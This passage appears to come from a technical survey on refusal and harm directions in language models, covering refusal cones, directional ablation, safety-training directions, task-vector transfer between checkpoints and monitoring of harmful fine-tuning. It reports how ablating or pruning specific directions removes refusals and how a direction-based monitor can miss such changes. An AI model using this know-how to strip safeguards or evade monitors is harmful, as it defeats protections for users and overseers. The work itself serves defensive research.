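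Cones of up to five dimensions were found in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models tested. The weakest sampled directions worked less well as dimensions were added, so the limit isn't sharp. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, performance dropped considerably beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, possibly because their activation vectors have more entries.

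A five-dimensional cone may reflect fewer than five separate mechanisms. If refusal needs several steps in a row, blocking any one step stops it, so each step's direction will pass the ablation test. Perpendicular directions can also interact. Suppose an early layer represents a feature along (1, 0), and the next layer copies that value into the second entry. Removing (1, 0) in the early layer then also reduces what later appears along (0, 1). Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction between perpendicular refusal directions.

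They therefore introduced a stricter test, in which ablating either direction must leave the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly passed this test with each other and with the mean-difference direction. Most were individually weaker than the mean-difference direction. In Gemma 2 2B, however, ablating four or more of them together produced a higher attack success rate than ablating the mean-difference direction, with diminishing returns beyond four.

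This is good evidence that the mean-difference direction doesn't fully account for refusal, because the model can stop refusing while its activations still align with that direction about as much as before. A monitor that tracked only that direction could miss the change. The evidence that the model normally uses the new directions is weaker. Wollschläger and colleagues trained prompt suffixes that suppressed one of them, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. But they also trained the suffixes to make the model start a compliant answer, which alone could have caused many of the jailbreaks.

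### Directions added by safety training

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied what safety fine-tuning adds to a model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse a range of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. At each layer, they fitted a linear map that predicts the activation after training from the activation before it:

x_after ≈ Wx_before + b

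If training changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so W − I describes the part of the shift that depends on the input. Its singular value decomposition ranks the directions by how much they contribute. The effective rank k is the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values add up to a chosen share τ of the total:

(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_n²) ≥ τ

The effective rank depends on τ as well as on the model. For example, if the squared singular values are 6, 2, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 2 at τ = 0.8 and 3 at τ = 0.9.

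With supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers for every τ tested. It rose to a peak around layer 20 and fell back to 1 at the last layer. With direct preference optimisation, the rank was still rising at the last layer. A developer who measured only an early layer, or only the last layer of the supervised fine-tuned model, would have concluded that training added a single direction.

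Removing the largest direction at layer 25 was enough to eliminate the model's ability to refuse, but training also produced smaller directions that affect refusal of particular kinds of request. Removing the sixth-largest direction at layer 14 eliminated refusals of PAIR, one type of jailbreak, and left the model able to refuse the other types.

This example also shows why effective rank is a poor stopping rule. It measures how far activations moved along a direction, not how much harm depends on it. A developer who kept only the five largest directions at layer 14 would have discarded the direction for PAIR.

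### One direction for each kind of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included refusals on safety grounds, refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities, and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. For each category, the researchers subtracted the mean activation on 32 benign prompts from the mean on 32 prompts that the model should decline (or, for mistaken refusals, tends to decline).

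In the Gemma model, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals over missing information or abilities formed another. Some of the difference is probably noise, since 32 prompts per side is a small sample compared with those in the steering-vector experiments described earlier. But noise alone is unlikely to produce such sensible clusters.

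Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly every prompt, harmful or benign. Joad and colleagues interpret this as a single control for whether the model refuses, with the choice of direction mainly affecting how the refusal is worded. But the results they highlight come from strong steering, where almost all the refusal rates are near 100%, so differences between directions would be hard to detect.

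Ablation separated the directions much more clearly. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing.

| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Harmless requests refused by mistake | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
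| All 11 categories mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The last row also uses one direction, estimated from prompts drawn from all the categories. In Gemma, it removed 81.1% of refusals, while the best single-category direction removed 14.1%. Before adding a second direction, a developer should check whether a single direction estimated from more varied data works better.

The low figures for general safety refusals are hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, where ablating that direction sharply reduced refusals in the safety categories but left refusal rates at 0.3 to 0.5 in the non-safety ones. A different mix of test prompts may explain part of this. The mixed direction also had an advantage because it drew on every category in the comparison, so the table doesn't show how well it would work on a new kind of refusal.

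### From activations to weights

The number of activation directions doesn't determine the number of weight directions. Let the columns of Q be five perpendicular refusal directions in activation space. Removing all five from a matrix W changes it by −QQᵀW. This change has rank at most five, but it is a single direction in weight space. One weight direction can therefore affect many activation directions, so the number of independent weight directions has to be measured separately.

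*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (Arturi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when fine-tuning on different tasks causes emergent misalignment, the weights change within overlapping low-rank subspaces. The right baseline is the overlap with a harmless run in the same format, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and useful updates also overlap far more than random updates do.

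Another way to look for shared structure is to mix two fine-tuned models, using the weights (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B for t between 0 and 1. A midpoint model that is still misaligned shows that the two changes are compatible, but not that they share a direction. In the two-route example, suppose one run learns only route A and the other only route B, and each route works half as well in the midpoint model. The routes then succeed 40% and 25% of the time, and the model gives harmful answers to 55% of requests (1 − 0.6 × 0.75), even though the two runs share nothing.

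*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a shared part. In this pruning study, discussed in the previous section, setting roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights to zero greatly reduced harmful answers. In an 8-billion-parameter model, that is about 40,000 to 80,000 weights.

Orgad and colleagues excluded prompts that belong to two kinds of harm, so those prompts can't explain the transfer between harm types. For example, a request for malware that steals personal data wasn't used to select the malware weights when the test was on privacy violations.

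Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored harmful answers in the models whose shared weights had been pruned, though some of the recovered answers had the structure of a harmful answer without usable content. The models may have learned to use other weights or relearned the pruned ones. Orgad and colleagues also note that the pruned weights aren't the whole mechanism, since a model that keeps only those weights stops working altogether.

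Emergent misalignment seems to need its own estimate, since pruning these shared weights only occasionally reduced it. The weights chosen from bad-advice data seem fairly specific to the broad misalignment, because models still learned the narrow bad advice when those weights were pruned before fine-tuning. One direction is therefore unlikely to be enough to cover both kinds of harm.

### Choosing the rank

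The rank is the number of independent directions a developer keeps. One way to choose it starts with estimating a direction for each of several kinds of harm, such as fraud, weapons, malware and harassment. Each estimate should be a paired difference from the same starting model (and, with LoRA, the same starting A matrix), scaled to length 1 so that the harm type with the largest weight change doesn't dominate.

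The developer makes the m estimates the columns of a matrix D and computes its singular values. D has one row per model weight, but the developer can get the singular values from the m-by-m table of cosines DᵀD, whose eigenvalues are their squares. If every pair of estimates has cosine c, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (m − 1)c and each of the others is 1 − c.

If 11 estimates have a cosine of 0.5 between every pair, the eigenvalues are 6 and ten copies of 0.5. That cosine is roughly the middle of the range that Joad and colleagues report for activations. The first direction covers 6/11, or 55%, of the total squared length, and each of the others covers 4.5%. The estimates share a strong direction, but the other ten directions cover equal shares, so there is no obvious place to stop adding directions after the first.

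The developer can check whether the small eigenvalues reflect real differences between harm types by estimating the direction for one harm type several times, with new data each time. If these estimates have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, 11 of them would give small eigenvalues of 0.1 from noise alone, so small eigenvalues of 0.5 across harm types suggest real differences. If the cosine is only 0.5, noise explains everything beyond the first direction, and the developer needs better estimates before adding more directions.

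The next step is to test behaviour. The developer leaves one harm type out of D, fine-tunes the model on data that includes that type, and projects the first k directions out of the resulting update. The test then measures harmful answers of the left-out type and performance on useful tasks, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. In an invented example with 500 harmful test prompts, the results might be:

| Directions projected out | Harmful answers | Maths accuracy |
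|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 70% |
| 1 | 22% | 69% |
| 2 | 11% | 68% |
| 3 | 10% | 64% |
| 4 | 10% | 59% |

Two directions are the best choice here. Adding a third lowers harm by one point, which is within the sampling error, and reduces maths accuracy by four points. A real test would also track harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as in the specificity test.

It's better to compare the whole curve than a single row. Orgad and colleagues varied how many weights they pruned and plotted the harm removed against the accuracy lost. If harm falls steeply before utility does, the first few directions are fairly specific to harm. If the two fall together from the start, adding directions just undoes the fine-tuning. The useful-task control from the specificity test applies here too.

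The direction with the largest singular value isn't always the best one to add next. For PAIR, the important direction had the sixth-largest value, so the developer should also try some smaller directions out of order. The developer should test each candidate with the already chosen directions removed, because in the two-route example removing B made a difference of 10 points on its own and 50 points once A was gone.

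Subtracting singular directions requires care with signs. Suppose two harm types have directions d₁ and d₂ with a cosine of 0.5. The first singular direction points along d₁ + d₂ and the second along d₁ − d₂. Subtracting the second moves the model away from the first type of harm and towards the second type. Projecting it out avoids this problem because projection only stops movement along the line. When subtracting, it is safer to use positive multiples of the original estimates, d₁ and d₂. Wollschläger and colleagues excluded negative coefficients from their cones for the same reason.

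*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) protects several activation directions at once. It starts from a k-dimensional refusal cone and penalises the squared length of any change that fine-tuning makes within the cone's span. The squared length ignores sign, so the method penalises changes that strengthen refusal as much as changes that weaken it. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep refusals as they were, but each extra direction also restricts what the model can learn from the new task.

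The chosen rank applies to one model, one checkpoint and one definition of harm. Nadaf uses a rank-four subspace for the persona behind emergent misalignment, but we can infer little from that about how many directions a model needs for giving weapons advice. Later training can also change the rank needed, since the directions for different harm subcategories may not move together. A later section covers this question using Olmo checkpoints.

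## Carrying a weight direction to a later checkpoint

After a developer estimates a harm direction at one checkpoint, further training changes the model's weights. The developer can still subtract the old vector or compare new updates with it, because it has the right number of entries, but these calculations don't show whether the vector is still related to harm.

### Why a direction can expire

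Let h be the model's loss on harmful answers, so a lower h means that harmful answers are more likely. For a small step u from the weights θ,

h(θ + u) ≈ h(θ) + g · u

where g is the gradient of h at θ. The one-step harm direction is −g/‖g‖. If ordinary training then moves the weights by δ, the gradient becomes approximately

g′ ≈ g + Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of h. Each entry of H gives the rate at which the gradient for one weight changes as another weight moves, so training can change the gradient for a weight that it never touched.

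The direction barely changes when Hδ is much shorter than g. If Hδ is at most ε times as long as g, the cosine between the old and new directions is at least √(1 − ε²). This bound is 0.995 for ε = 0.1 and 0.87 for ε = 0.5, and there is no guarantee once ε reaches 1. The move δ must also be short enough that H stays roughly constant along it.

Whether the direction still holds depends on the curvature along δ as well as the length of δ. Even a short move can turn the harmful gradient where the curvature is high, but a long move through weights that barely affect that gradient leaves its direction intact. For the same curvature, a small gradient turns more easily than a large one, so defences such as Booster, which deliberately shrink the harmful gradient, may leave a direction that becomes outdated sooner.

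Once the later checkpoint exists, a developer can compute the gradient there on the same harmful examples, without the approximation, and take its cosine with the old gradient. For short steps, that cosine is the fraction of the new direction's effect that the old direction still has.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and outputs their product, ab. The harmful loss is (ab − 1)²/2, so the model is fully harmful when its output is 1. The gradient of this loss is ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a).

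| Weights (a, b) | Output | Harmful loss | Gradient | Harm direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.09 | 0.41 | (−0.82, −0.09) | (0.99, 0.11) |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | (0, 0) | none |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

The models at (0, 1) and (1, 0) have perpendicular harm directions, but we can't distinguish them with a behavioural test because they have the same output and loss.

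At (1, 0), the old direction is useless for all three purposes. Adding or subtracting it changes only a, and the output stays at 0. Projecting it out of harmful training keeps a fixed, but b can still rise from 0 to 1, which makes the model fully harmful. A monitor would measure a cosine of 0 between that harmful update and the old direction.

The second derivatives indicate here that the old direction may not hold after the move to (1, 0). At (0, 1), the rows of H are (1, −1) and (−1, 0). The move is δ = (1, −1), so Hδ = (2, −1), more than twice as long as the gradient. For the short move to (0.1, 0.9), the length of Hδ is only 0.22, and the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.99.

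Training could also reach (1, 0) through (0, 0), with the output at 0 throughout. The first leg, from (0, 1) to (0, 0), is perpendicular to the harm direction, but it reduces the harmful gradient to zero. So a harm direction can stop being valid even if later training stays perpendicular to it.

The direction turns because the model multiplies its weights together. Transformers do this too. Attention layers, for instance, multiply query and key matrices, and LoRA multiplies B and A. For LoRA, using the product BA removes this source of rotation. In the toy model, the loss as a function of the product w = ab is (w − 1)²/2, and the harm direction points towards higher w wherever w is below 1.

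### The linear regime

There is one setting in which a stored vector keeps its effect. If f(x; θ) is the model's output for input x before any final conversion to probabilities, then close to the starting weights θ₀,

f(x; θ₀ + u) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)u

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, taken at θ₀. Where this approximation holds, adding a task vector τ changes the output by J(x)τ, whatever else training has added. Two task vectors together change it by J(x)τ₁ + J(x)τ₂. The harmful gradient can still turn, because the loss isn't linear in the output, but τ itself has the same effect as before.

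Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard built on this idea in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), which fine-tunes the linear approximation instead of the full network. Adding vectors without interference also requires that each vector not change the model's behaviour on the other tasks' inputs, a property called weight disentanglement. *EnchTable* (2025), which summarises this line of work, reports that tangent-space fine-tuning strengthens disentanglement and gives purer vectors. Its method fine-tunes a stand-in model on harmful data under a similar constraint, then merges the resulting safety vector into other fine-tuned models.

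Ordinary fine-tuning has no such constraint. Subtracting the toxic vector from GPT-2 Small didn't have the opposite effect to training, which already showed that the effects weren't fully linear. For current models, moving one task vector between checkpoints gives the clearest sign of where the linear approximation fails.

### A maths vector at five checkpoints of one model

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took five checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2 7B. The first three come from general web training, at 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. The last two come from a second stage, at 6,000 and 12,000 steps, which used higher-quality data and more science and maths. The researchers fine-tuned every checkpoint on the same 220,000 maths examples, computed each task vector, and added it to the other checkpoints without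 further training.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for three of the target checkpoints.

| Vector added | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| From checkpoint 1 | 32.0% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| From checkpoint 2 | 39.8% | 25.9% | 17.3% |
| From checkpoint 3 | – | 68.6% | 70.3% |
| From checkpoint 4 | 22.6% | – | 77.1% |
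| From checkpoint 5 | 24.0% | 72.9% | – |
| Fresh fine-tuning | 60.4% | 75.7% | 75.5% |

At checkpoint 5, the vector from checkpoint 4 did as well as fresh fine-tuning, since the 1.6-point difference is about the size of the sampling error. The vector from checkpoint 3 gave roughly half the gain. The two oldest vectors cut accuracy from 65.5% to below 20%.

If the five checkpoints had shared one linear regime, each vector would have had the same effect on the outputs at all five. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when two checkpoints are linearly connected, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between them.

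The number of training steps is a poor guide to how well a vector will work at a later checkpoint. The vector from checkpoint 2 gave 43% of the possible gain at checkpoint 3, 329,000 steps later, while the vector from checkpoint 3 gave 37% at checkpoint 4, after only 6,000 steps on new data. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because checkpoint 4 had already learned much of the maths.

These experiments concern maths, but if subtracting an expired harm vector caused similar damage, the attack success rate could fall simply because the model had stopped writing coherent answers.

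Transfer can also succeed between public releases. Lin and colleagues subtracted the weights of the base Llama 3.0 8B from those of its instruction-tuned version, then added the difference to the base Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on IFEval, an instruction-following test, rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, above the 80.5% of the official instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.6% to 79.8%, below the official model's 86.5%.

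Some parts of a weight direction may stay valid longer than others as training continues. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) reports that continued training of a base model mainly changes the task knowledge in feed-forward layers and has little effect on the task patterns in attention. It therefore trains adapters to depend less on the feed-forward layers, and these adapters keep their performance when the base model is updated. If harmful behaviour follows the same pattern, a harm direction restricted to attention matrices should stay valid longer, though this would need testing. The adapter method does not extend to models that are pre-trained again from scratch.

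### Why vectors from successive stages look alike

A natural check is to compare task vectors from successive checkpoints and trust the direction if the cosines are high. *ACLArena* shows how this can mislead. Its Qwen3-8B model learned mathematics, then search, then e-commerce customer service, then instruction following. These are the cosines between the model's total displacements from the original base after each stage:

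| | Search | E-commerce | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Search | | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| E-commerce | | | 0.98 |

The researchers warn against treating the large cosines as evidence that the tasks are similar, since shared training history also raises them. For example, if a model has two weights, and the first stage changes them by (3, 0) and the second by (0, 4), the two changes are perpendicular. But the total changes after each stage are (3, 0) and (3, 4), which have a cosine of 0.6 because both include the first stage's change. As reported earlier, the cosines in ACLArena are close to zero once the shared history is removed. That comparison used only the reinforcement-learning part of each stage, although the search and e-commerce stages also included supervised fine-tuning.

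A high cosine between totals doesn't mean that behaviour stayed the same either. The last stage of training, from the e-commerce checkpoint to the instruction-following one, moved the weights a short distance compared with everything before it, and the cosine between the two totals is 0.98. Over that stage, the score on an instruction-following test rose from 41.3 to 84.8, and accuracy on a question-answering test that the model answers by searching rose from 14.6 to 33.5.

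To compute a harm direction, the developer should therefore subtract the weights of the checkpoint where each harmful run started. If that checkpoint is θ_t, the direction is θ_t,harm − θ_t. Subtracting the original base θ₀ instead would also include the changes from every training stage since then. A near-zero cosine between an ordinary training stage and the harm direction doesn't show on its own that the direction survived that stage, because a perpendicular move removed the harm direction in the two-weight example.

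### Correcting vectors between separately trained models

Several groups have tried to adjust a task vector before adding it to a different model. Their experiments mostly use separately pre-trained models, which is a harder case than two checkpoints of one run. They also test ordinary tasks, mainly image classification, rather than harm.

The simplest repair uses gradients from the new model. In *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025) compute the gradient g of the task loss at the new weights. They keep each entry of the old vector τ whose sign matches that of the same entry in −g, and set the others to zero. For example, if τ = (3, −1, 2) and g = (−1, −2, 0.5), then g · τ = −3 + 2 + 1 = 0, so adding a small multiple of τ to the new weights leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Only the first entry passes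 the sign test, so the masked vector is (3, 0, 0). Its dot product with g is −3, so adding a small multiple of it lowers the loss.

This guarantee holds only for small steps, and it holds for any starting vector, even a random one. The method's success is therefore weak evidence that the old vector itself carried over. One of the researchers' variants gives further reason for doubt. It kept only the old vector's magnitudes and took all the signs from the new gradient. With one example per class, it averaged 64.2% accuracy, compared with 64.5% for the standard mask. Masking a random vector with the same gradient signs would show how much the old vector contributes.

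In *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025) assume that two models may represent the same features in rotated coordinates. They replace each layer's update Δ with UᵀΔU, where U is a rotation (or reflection), so the update keeps its length and rank. They learn U by gradient descent on 100 labelled images per dataset. Each layer's U has many parameters, so training it may teach the model part of the task directly. A random vector put through the same procedure would be a useful control.

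Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, rotate the read and write parts separately. In gradient descent, each example's contribution to an update is an output-side gradient, which forms the write part, times an input activation, which forms the read part. The researchers record both in the two models for a small set of examples and find the rotation that best matches each pair. The corrected vector is

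τ_new = R_outᵀ τ R_in

Both rotations are needed. With 100 examples, rotating only the read side gave 61.2% accuracy, below the untouched model's 62.2%. Rotating only the write side gave 70.5%, and rotating both gave 79.7%.

The table shows average accuracy in the main comparisons, using five examples per class for sign masking on images and for bilinear alignment.

| Correction and test | Target model untouched | Old vector added as it was | Corrected vector | Fresh fine-tuning |
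|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign masking, images | 54.4% | 54.8% | 67.6% | 94.7% |
| Sign masking, text | 43.5% | 42.1% | 58.5% | 89.4% |
| Orthogonal alignment, images | 51.8% | 51.5% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
| Bilinear alignment, images | 62.2% | 54.2% | 80.0% | 92.9% |

Without correction, the old vectors either didn't help or did harm. Sign masking recovered about a third of the gain from full fine-tuning, and bilinear alignment recovered 58%. Orthogonal alignment seems to have nearly matched fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning baseline was trained on only the same small set of images. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that reorders one model's units to match the other's. That method reached only 63.7% in Son and colleagues' tests.

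The first and last rows use the same pair of pre-trained image models, but adding the vector unchanged had no effect in one and caused an eight-point drop in the other. The scaling coefficient probably explains much of this difference. Rinaldi and Panariello's group chose it on validation data, which allows a bad vector to be scaled down almost to zero. A developer who finds that adding an old harm vector doesn't reduce performance should check whether the chosen coefficient was close to zero.

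All three corrections need labelled examples and gradients at the later checkpoint. For harm, this means running harmful examples through that checkpoint, which is already enough for a new one-step estimate. With five examples per class, sign masking beat fine-tuning on the same examples only slightly, 67.6% to 65.0%. Correcting an old vector therefore makes most sense when harmful examples are scarce. A developer who still has the original harmful dataset is usually better off estimating the direction again.

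### Harm and safety vectors after more fine-tuning

The closest evidence on harm comes from adding a safety vector, roughly the reverse of a harm vector, to models that have since learned other tasks. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) tested this on models fine-tuned on code, maths and instructions in three languages. Adding the vector reduced harmfulness from 18.6% to 5.1% in models with parameter-efficient fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% in models with full fine-tuning, while preserving most of their task performance. So a safety vector can still work after at least a modest amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

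*A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024), from another group, reports less success with the same method, which improved safety but was much less effective on models with severe safety problems. This is consistent with a vector that loses accuracy as the model moves further away, but badly compromised models may simply need a larger correction.

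*LSSF* (2026) reverses a harmful fine-tuning vector and adds only its low-rank part to a model trained on another task. The reasoning is that harmful fine-tuning produces a low-rank drift away from safety, which is worth reversing, and a separate component that impairs general performance, which is not. Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments cast some doubt on this, because the leading terms of the updates they studied carried both useful learning and harm.

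Bao, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) ran a much larger study, *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. They fine-tuned each copy of a model on only one kind of data: harmful compliance, refusals or benign tasks. They averaged the weight updates within each group and kept these averages fixed as references. They then approximated each new update as a non-negative mixture of the harmful and non-harmful references and scored it by the harmful share of the mixture.

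The tests covered 190 fine-tuned copies of each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with training data that ranged from 0% to 100% harmful. The score ranked the copies by their harmful share almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. Scores were much lower when refusals replaced the compliant answers to the same harmful prompts, so the score wasn't just detecting dangerous topics. This separation is far better than the small cosine gaps reported for SafeOff.

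Every update in Bao and colleagues' study started from the same base model as the references. The study therefore shows that a stored reference can detect new harmful updates to that base model, but it leaves multi-stage training to future work. After another stage of training, the harmful reference might no longer work, even if it still worked perfectly for updates to the original base model.

One of their results suggests that a stored reference may remain useful for monitoring longer than for subtraction. They estimated harmful-versus-non-harmful directions separately with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and the cosine between the two was near zero in Llama (0.006), Mistral (0.004) and Qwen (0.003), but 0.951 in OLMo. References from one kind of fine-tuning still ranked models from the other kind well, with correlations of 0.916 to 0.991.

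This is possible because ranking requires only a small component that grows consistently with harmful training. Random directions over hundreds of millions of weights have cosines of around 0.00005, so a cosine of 0.006 can be a clear signal. But projecting out a direction whose cosine with the right one is 0.006 would remove less than 0.01% of the right direction's squared length.

### The experiment that is still needed

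We have not yet found a study that applies one harm task vector to several later checkpoints of the same model and compares it with a new vector estimated at each checkpoint. The next section covers measurements of drift in activation directions, but these can't replace this test because they concern activation space rather than weight space.

A researcher could test whether a harm direction carries over to later checkpoints by using a model with public checkpoints from successive training stages, such as OLMo 3 7B. They would estimate the harm vector at each checkpoint as a paired difference, preferably with full fine-tuning. Repeating each pair of runs with a second seed would show how much two estimates differ at the same checkpoint.

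The test then needs harmful models, because an aligned checkpoint may already refuse nearly all harmful requests. The researcher makes a second harmful copy of each later checkpoint, using new harmful examples, and subtracts each of four vectors from it separately: the old harm vector, the fresh harm vector, an old useful-task vector and a random vector. The rescaling, range of strengths and measurements are the same as in the specificity test.

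A simple summary is the share of the fresh vector's effect that the old one retains:

retained share = (drop from old − drop from random) / (drop from fresh − drop from random)

If the fresh vector lowers the attack success rate by 30 points, the old one by 18 and the random one by 2, the old vector retains 16/28, or 57%, of the fresh vector's effect after subtracting the random vector's 2 points from both. The comparison is fair only if the edited models have equal utility.

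The researcher should also record the distance between checkpoints, the cosine between their harmful gradients, and the length of Hδ relative to g. Five checkpoints give ten pairs of an earlier and a later checkpoint, enough for a first look at which measurement best predicts the retained share. The gradient cosine is the most promising because it needs only a few passes over stored harmful examples, so a developer could compute it after every stage of training.

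## Tracking the direction through training and keeping it current

Researchers have tracked activation directions through training in much more detail than weight directions. The activation results show when a model's internal vectors change most and whether its behaviour changes with them, but they are only indirect evidence about weight directions. A weight direction may change at other times, because its effect depends on every other weight that training has changed.

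### Seven kinds of harm across 39 checkpoints

In an exploratory report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace traced harmfulness directions through all of Olmo 3 7B's training. Their 39 checkpoints run from the randomly initialised model, through three stages of pre-training, to the versions after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. At each checkpoint they computed one direction for each of seven categories: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violations and violence. Each direction is the mean activation on about 1,000 harmful prompts minus the mean on the same number of ordinary ones.

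All the activations come from layer 15, where a general harm direction best separated the two kinds of prompt in the final model. Early checkpoints may represent harm better at another layer, in which case their layer 15 directions would perform worse than the best ones available.

The directions separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly even in the untrained random model. A random network turns different words into different vectors, so a few words that appear mainly in the harmful prompts are enough to separate them. Maruyama and Pace then had a language model reword the test prompts. At early checkpoints, the AUC (the chance that a harmful prompt scores above a harmless one) fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories, but it stayed close to 1 for violence and privacy.

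The random model scored near the chance level of 0.5 on a stricter test from Wang and colleagues, where the harmless prompts are copies of the harmful ones with the harmful content replaced. A developer tracking AUC on the original test would have seen it stay near its maximum for most of training, while the directions changed a great deal.

Maruyama and Pace measured that change by comparing each direction with itself at every other checkpoint. The cosine similarities formed three blocks: early and middle pre-training, late pre-training up to the base model, and post-training. Directions were similar within a block and much less similar between blocks. The largest shift came between the base model and supervised fine-tuning. It appeared in all seven categories and largely persisted through preference training. The number of training steps between those two checkpoints is unknown, so the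 shift may be partly due to a long stretch of training.

### Directions that move together

The seven directions changed almost together, and the mean activation on harmless prompts moved at the same points in training. This suggests that training reorganised the model's activations as a whole, with no change specific to how it represents harm.

A rotation would have this effect. If training multiplied every activation by a rotation matrix R, each direction rᵢ would become Rrᵢ, and

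(Rrᵢ) · (Rrⱼ) = rᵢ · rⱼ

If the directions for all categories rotated together, the cosines between them would stay the same however far they turned. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. A quarter turn changes them to (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), which also have a cosine of 0.8, but each is now perpendicular to its old version. A developer who compared categories only within the new checkpoint would not detect that both stored directions were out of date.

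Maruyama and Pace raise the open question of whether one such map explains most of the change in Olmo. If it does, a developer could fit the map on harmless text and use it to carry all seven directions forward at once.

The directions for the harm categories never merged, and their cosines with the general harm direction mostly settled within the first few thousand steps. Violence and non-violent crime stayed close to general harm, discrimination was further away, and hate speech and especially privacy were further still. Supervised fine-tuning moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to general harm. The number of directions needed to cover these categories therefore probably changed little after early pre-training, and may have fallen slightly at supervised fine-tuning. Part of the pattern was already present in the random model, so differences in wording must explain some of it.

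The most direct test of an old direction was to add it to the final model's activations. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made the output incoherent or had no reliable effect. Directions from about 100,000 steps onwards changed the refusal rate modestly, and those taken after post-training changed it much more. Adding the harmfulness direction could raise the refusal rate from a baseline of 31% to nearly 100%, while subtracting it lowered the rate only a little.

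By this measure, directions taken from the model before post-training worked poorly on the finished model. But refusal is an imperfect proxy for harmfulness. A base model has had little training in refusing, so its direction might capture harm quite well and still be only weakly linked to refusal.

### Drift within one fine-tuning run

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied a much shorter stretch of training. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary conversations. At several points they re-estimated the refusal direction and computed its cosine similarity with the original.

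The direction drifted throughout training, with a large shift after a single epoch and comparatively little in the last five. Du and colleagues attribute the early drift to the high initial loss, which produces large weight updates. The drift grew with depth in the Llama models, but was largest in the middle layers of Qwen2.

A developer who checks the direction only at the end of each run will discover most of its movement long after it happened.

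### The ProCon penalty

Du and colleagues then tried to prevent the drift with a method called ProCon, short for projection constraint. Let r be the original model's unit refusal direction at some layer, and x the activation at one token of a training answer. The refusal component of that activation is

z = rᵀx

The method records this number as z₀ before training and penalises any change from it:

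L = L_task + α Σ |z_t − z₀|

Here L_task is the ordinary training loss, z_t is the refusal component at training step t, and α sets the penalty's strength. The sum runs over all layers and all answer tokens, and the method averages it over the training examples.

Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation starts at (1, 2), so that z₀ = 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. If training moves the activation to (3, 0.5), z is still 2.2 and the penalty is zero. If training moves it to (3, 2) instead, z rises to 3.4 and the penalty is 1.2α. The penalty doesn't restrict movement perpendicular to r.

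The penalty does not fully fix the angle of a re-estimated direction. Let m be the original difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and m′ the difference after training. If every refusal component stayed exactly the same, m′ would keep the length ‖m‖ along r, and its cosine with r would be

cos = ‖m‖ / ‖m′‖

The direction could still turn by gaining length perpendicular to r. If m′ were 25% longer than m, the cosine would be 0.8.

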